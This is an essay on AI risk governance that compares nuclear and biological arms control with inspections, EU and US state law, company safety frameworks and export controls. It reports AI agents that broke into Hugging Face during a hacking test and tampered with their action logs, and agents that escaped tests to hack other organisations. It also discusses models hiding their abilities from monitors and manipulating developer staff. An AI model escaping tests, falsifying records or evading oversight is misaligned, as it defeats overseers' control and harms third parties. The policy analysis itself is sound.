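Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without finding the secret programme. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers, such as testing dust for traces of uranium. These inspections work because enriching uranium takes special equipment and tends to leave traces. By contrast, a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow anthrax, and a government could destroy the evidence and later start again from a tiny sample. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose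 companies' secrets.

AI is easier to monitor during training, when it resembles nuclear technology, than afterwards, when it resembles biology. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. But an inspector inside one couldn't tell by looking whether the chips were being used to design a medicine or a cyberattack. A copy of a small model would be about as easy to hide as a vial of bacteria.

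Mauricio Baker makes the best-known case for optimism. He studied how inspectors checked nuclear agreements and argued in 2023 that inspecting AI might be no harder than the problems those inspectors had already managed, provided that inspections focused on chips. According to Hatz, Baker's conclusion depends on governments developing the technical methods and institutions in advance. For example, chips could keep tamper-proof records of their work, which inspectors could check without reading a company's secrets.

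Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for forbidden training. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99^300). If the owner uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent, but 100 chips can do far less. This assumes that the records haven't been falsified and that inspectors know the data centre exists. Inspectors who checked only what Iraq had declared missed its secret programme.

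Baker's argument is convincing for very large training projects, but it will weaken as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls. Governments could make rules about behaviour where they can't count the technology. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Countries could give similar notice before a large training run. Klyman and Piliero also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal companies' secrets by hacking, but American officials later accused China of breaking it.

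### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Studying dangerous organisms requires keeping them, so biologists contain them. Laboratories in many countries use four biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous work. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI safety levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels.

| Level | Biology laboratory | AI model, as Anthropic first defined it |
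|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless microbes on an open bench | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Moderate dangers such as salmonella, with restricted access | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but not much more help than a search engine |
| 3 | Germs that can kill when inhaled, such as tuberculosis, with inward airflow and double doors | Much more help with a catastrophic attack than other means give, or some ability to act by itself |
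| 4 | Usually untreatable diseases such as Ebola, with sealed suits or cabinets | Not defined until models came closer to it |

Precautions should depend on how dangerous something is and should be ready before the work starts. A company that follows this principle has to decide, before it has a finished product to sell, what to test for and what it will do if the result is bad.

Biologists, however, usually know which organism they have. AI developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, so they may have to contain it before they know which safety level it needs. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. AI companies also contain a model mainly until they are ready to release it, whereas laboratories don't intend to release Ebola to the public. Anthropic's safety levels therefore had to include safeguards on what customers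 can do, which have no real counterpart in a laboratory.

Pathogens escape from even the best laboratories. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox from a laboratory and died, after doctors had eliminated the disease everywhere else. Health workers vaccinated and isolated the people she had met, and the outbreak ended with one other case. Containing an escaped AI system would mean finding every copy.

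*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends studying rogue AI on a computer that isn't connected to any other, which would be the closest equivalent to a biosafety level 4 laboratory. It also points out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect AI's misbehaviour, so an AI, unlike a smallpox virus, could learn about the safety measures used against it.

### What Hiroshima did

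The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left little doubt about what nuclear weapons do. Bodini, Chesterman and Wasil, three of the researchers in Hatz's review, note that there is no similar agreement about AI. Some experts expect it to kill everyone, while others consider it an ordinary technology.

Governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons well before they agreed on how to control them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came about 25 years after the first bombs. By then the superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the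 bomb. Hiroshima helped create what scholars call the nuclear taboo, a sense that using these weapons would be shameful as well as dangerous, but governments also needed a shared interest before they would agree to controls.

Governments don't always need a catastrophe before they give up a weapon. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, although there had been no biological catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Nixon's decision was easier because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a country that already had nuclear ones. Governments expect AI to make them richer and stronger, so they would lose far more by giving it up.

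AI may also never have a single event that convinces everyone. If someone used AI to make a virus, many people would blame terrorism, and if AI contributed to a war, they would blame the leaders who fought it. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly carried out by AI, but it killed nobody and most people could ignore it. Governments were still able to respond after Hiroshima, but if the first unmistakable AI disaster were a superintelligence taking control, nobody would be able to negotiate a treaty afterwards.

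### Learning from a poor match

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that researchers often learn from the comparison without copying a nuclear policy. She disagrees with the many critics who think these differences make the comparison useless.

One study of AI competition combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races. It found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that safety research can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI company shouldn't leave its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, since rivals would probably be close behind. Some researchers take encouragement from the Baruch Plan. Although it failed, governments seriously discussed giving up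 control of the most powerful weapon ever made, so proposals for international control of AI chips may not be as outlandish as they seem.

Hatz is right that we can learn from why a nuclear policy doesn't fit AI. Asking why the IAEA couldn't simply inspect AI, for example, led researchers to concentrate on chips. But she included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of the researchers presumably thought the comparison worthwhile from the start. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show that their recommendations would work.

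Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept an arrangement that preserves one country's lead, a lesson that applies directly to controls on chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Several proposals for AI would similarly share its benefits with countries that accept limits. Those countries might want firmer guarantees, because the treaty's five nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, and 56 years later they still own most of the world's 12,187 warheads.

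## How do laws and AI companies classify the danger?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States treat AI both as a way to get older weapons and as a danger in itself. The European Union's code for AI companies covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Laws in California and New York cover help with weapons, serious crimes that an AI commits without supervision, and AI that escapes control. AI companies' own rules set their clearest limits on biological weapons. The companies disagree most about manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet set a limit.

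### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet these duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess four risks, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

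- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Cyber offence:** it does the same for large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model makes it possible to distort what people believe or do, by targeting either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

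The code doesn't set a number of deaths for any of these. Each signatory has to define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and decide which protections each level requires. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company may use a different test for other risks if levels of ability don't suit them, but it must define measurable levels for these four, so it needs them for manipulation as well as for nerve gas.

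AI companies set their own danger thresholds, so these can differ from one company to another. The International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, by contrast, is the same in every country.

The code's rules on theft are closer to weapons control. Companies must protect their model weights against several kinds of thief, including a group as capable as about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Nuclear sites also plan their security around a specified attacker. But a company doesn't have to guard a model that is weaker than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

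### More than 50 people or $1 billion

American state laws do set a number. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
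- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of weapons of mass destruction has a minimum number of victims, unlike the UN's. The minimum is low enough that the Tokyo subway attack might meet it once the seriously injured are counted.

The wording leaves out several dangers. The clause on cyberattacks doesn't cover a criminal who uses AI to hack a power grid but supervises each step. Harm that builds up over years is also excluded, because the law requires a single incident. The law doesn't mention manipulation, and a chatbot campaign that swung an election would not count, because it would kill nobody and destroy no property. However, the law does include theft by false pretences, so it would cover an unsupervised AI that tricked people out of more than $1 billion.

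The law also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is a legal version of uplift. Leaving other AI models out of the comparison matters because, if lawmakers compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little and none would ever count as dangerous.

Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas a government would want to know about missing plutonium long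 before anyone was hurt.

It is unclear whether the law would cover an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, because that attack hurt nobody. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But lawyers could argue over whether the tampering showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

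New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The governor negotiated changes to the law and signed them in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts before operating in the state, which is more like registering a business than licensing a nuclear reactor.

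Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start by making companies disclose what they do, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The 10^26 threshold will also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, developers will be able to match a 10^26 model with a tenth of the computing power in about 27 months, and neither state's law would cover the new model. California has told its technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. The European threshold of 10^25 has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold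 within a few years.

### What the companies measure

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks mostly set limits based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to kill people. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call ability an imperfect proxy for risk, but explain that risk estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very wide range and provide no clear threshold.

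OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021 rather than against the previous model. The top tier is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological one from start to finish without people.

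OpenAI has no such tiers for nuclear weapons. Its reasons are that a bomb requires material and equipment that are hard to get, and that nobody can study the question fully without secret information. Both reasons are sensible, but they leave OpenAI with no published limit for the weapon people most often compare with AI, although the European code and both state laws name it.

OpenAI's framework also states the threshold for harm more narrowly than California's law, referring to more than 50 deaths but not to the serious injuries that the law includes. A second document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the dangers the company considers most serious and defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic for legal purposes and still be too small for OpenAI's main safety policy.

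OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A model reaches the top tier if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from control. This describes the danger reasonably well but is very hard to test for, because a model that hides its abilities well enough will seem to belong in a lower tier.

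Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has thresholds for weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, and a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, has thresholds for help with known and new biological or chemical weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research. The policy has treated hacking as a subject to investigate, without a formal threshold, yet Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Outsiders cannot predict when a company will act without a threshold, as Anthropic did in this case.

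### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside hacking, weapons and AI that acts by itself. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the time that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so it would have had to hold back a model that was too persuasive.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning that AI adds something to existing dangers), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and looking for propaganda operations among its users.

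Some of this is convincing. A propaganda campaign depends on how many accounts it runs and how many people see them, and a test before release can't measure either. Changes of opinion also tend to fade, so the harm is usually neither instant nor permanent. But persuasion can be measured, since researchers have compared AI with champion debaters to within a few points. And an engineer persuaded to give an AI system her password could do irreversible damage in a minute.

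In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz disagreed with OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Under the old framework, persuasion became "critical" when a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argued that society may also need to respond to such a model, but that this doesn't excuse the company that builds it. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the company's reasoning. Its response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to put persuasion back, at least as a subject for research.

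Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final European code appeared. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. DeepMind didn't attach numbers to "substantially" or "severe", so testers still have to use a lot of judgement. Anthropic had written in 2024 that persuasion was not yet understood well enough for the company to make commitments.

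OpenAI's 2026 framework includes harmful manipulation again because of the European code, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers. This seems to fall short of the code's demand for measurable tiers, unless the full version that the company gives to regulators contains some. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's definition also differs from the code's in that it concentrates on elections, propaganda and other campaigns to sway the public, and doesn't mention people who make high-stakes decisions. A superintelligence would have most reason to manipulate these people, some of whom work at AI companies. Monitoring after release would come too late if a model had already deceived its developer's staff.

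| Rules | Help with weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Company must set measurable tiers | Company must set measurable tiers | Company must set measurable tiers | Company must set measurable tiers |
| California and New York | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Same figures, if the AI acts without human oversight | Same figures | Not named, but fraud and extortion by an unsupervised AI can count |
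| OpenAI, 2026 | Tiers for biological and chemical weapons, none for nuclear | Tiers | Tiers, mostly exploratory | No tiers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold for automated research, tentative approach to the rest | Threshold without numbers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | No formal threshold | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | No threshold |

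### What a threshold does for enforcement

A danger threshold can force a company to make a decision, as happened with hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked that finding and the Hugging Face attack to new safeguards that would affect how fast the company developed its models. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026).

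The threshold defined when OpenAI should act but not exactly what it should do. In 2025 a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified its response to critical abilities. In September 2026 the company proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* follows the example of aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings new complications.

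No persuasion test could have triggered the same process at OpenAI, because the company has no threshold for persuasion. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for example if it breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it. But a company that has promised nothing specific about manipulation is hard to penalize for breaking its framework on that subject. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. One commenter on that post argued that punishing false statements does more good than harm if companies must also describe the risks in enough detail. Otherwise, it is safest for a company's lawyers to write as little as possible.

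The European Union can impose much larger penalties than California. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

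The first cases will probably be about loss of control. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, from October 2026. A case about manipulation would be harder to bring, because the Commission would first have to show what an adequate threshold is.

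### A licence in all but name

The US government has acted against particular models without a published threshold. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

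Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market is unlikely to treat the next request as voluntary. But the system lacks much of what makes a licence fair. Someone applying to build a nuclear reactor can read the safety rules and challenge a refusal in court, whereas the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

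Governments have long used export controls to keep centrifuge parts and the ingredients of nerve gas from spreading, even though many of these goods also have peaceful uses. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. An online service with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality, so export controls can effectively ban it within the United States too.

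In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and it investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad over the internet. It dropped the case in 1996 and later relaxed most of its export controls on encryption, partly because anyone could already get the software. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models on the export-control list, using the same 10^26 threshold as California. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, shortly before companies had to comply.

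Congress may replace these improvised measures with a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, presumably including California's and New York's definitions of catastrophe. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House draft would suspend state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

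### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and large groups of linked computers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), companies would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

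Like the lists that govern nuclear and chemical exports, the Chinese draft classifies technologies rather than dangers. An official only has to check whether a model is on the list, not judge whether it is more likely to help a terrorist or to escape. Such rules are easier to enforce than a threshold for manipulation, but they can restrict harmless products. They serve commercial rivalry as well as safety, since a government may want to keep a valuable technology at home even if it isn't dangerous.

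The draft exempts technology that is already public through scientific papers or open-source releases. Older export controls usually exempt published information too, but the exemption leaves a bigger gap for AI because a downloaded model is ready to use.
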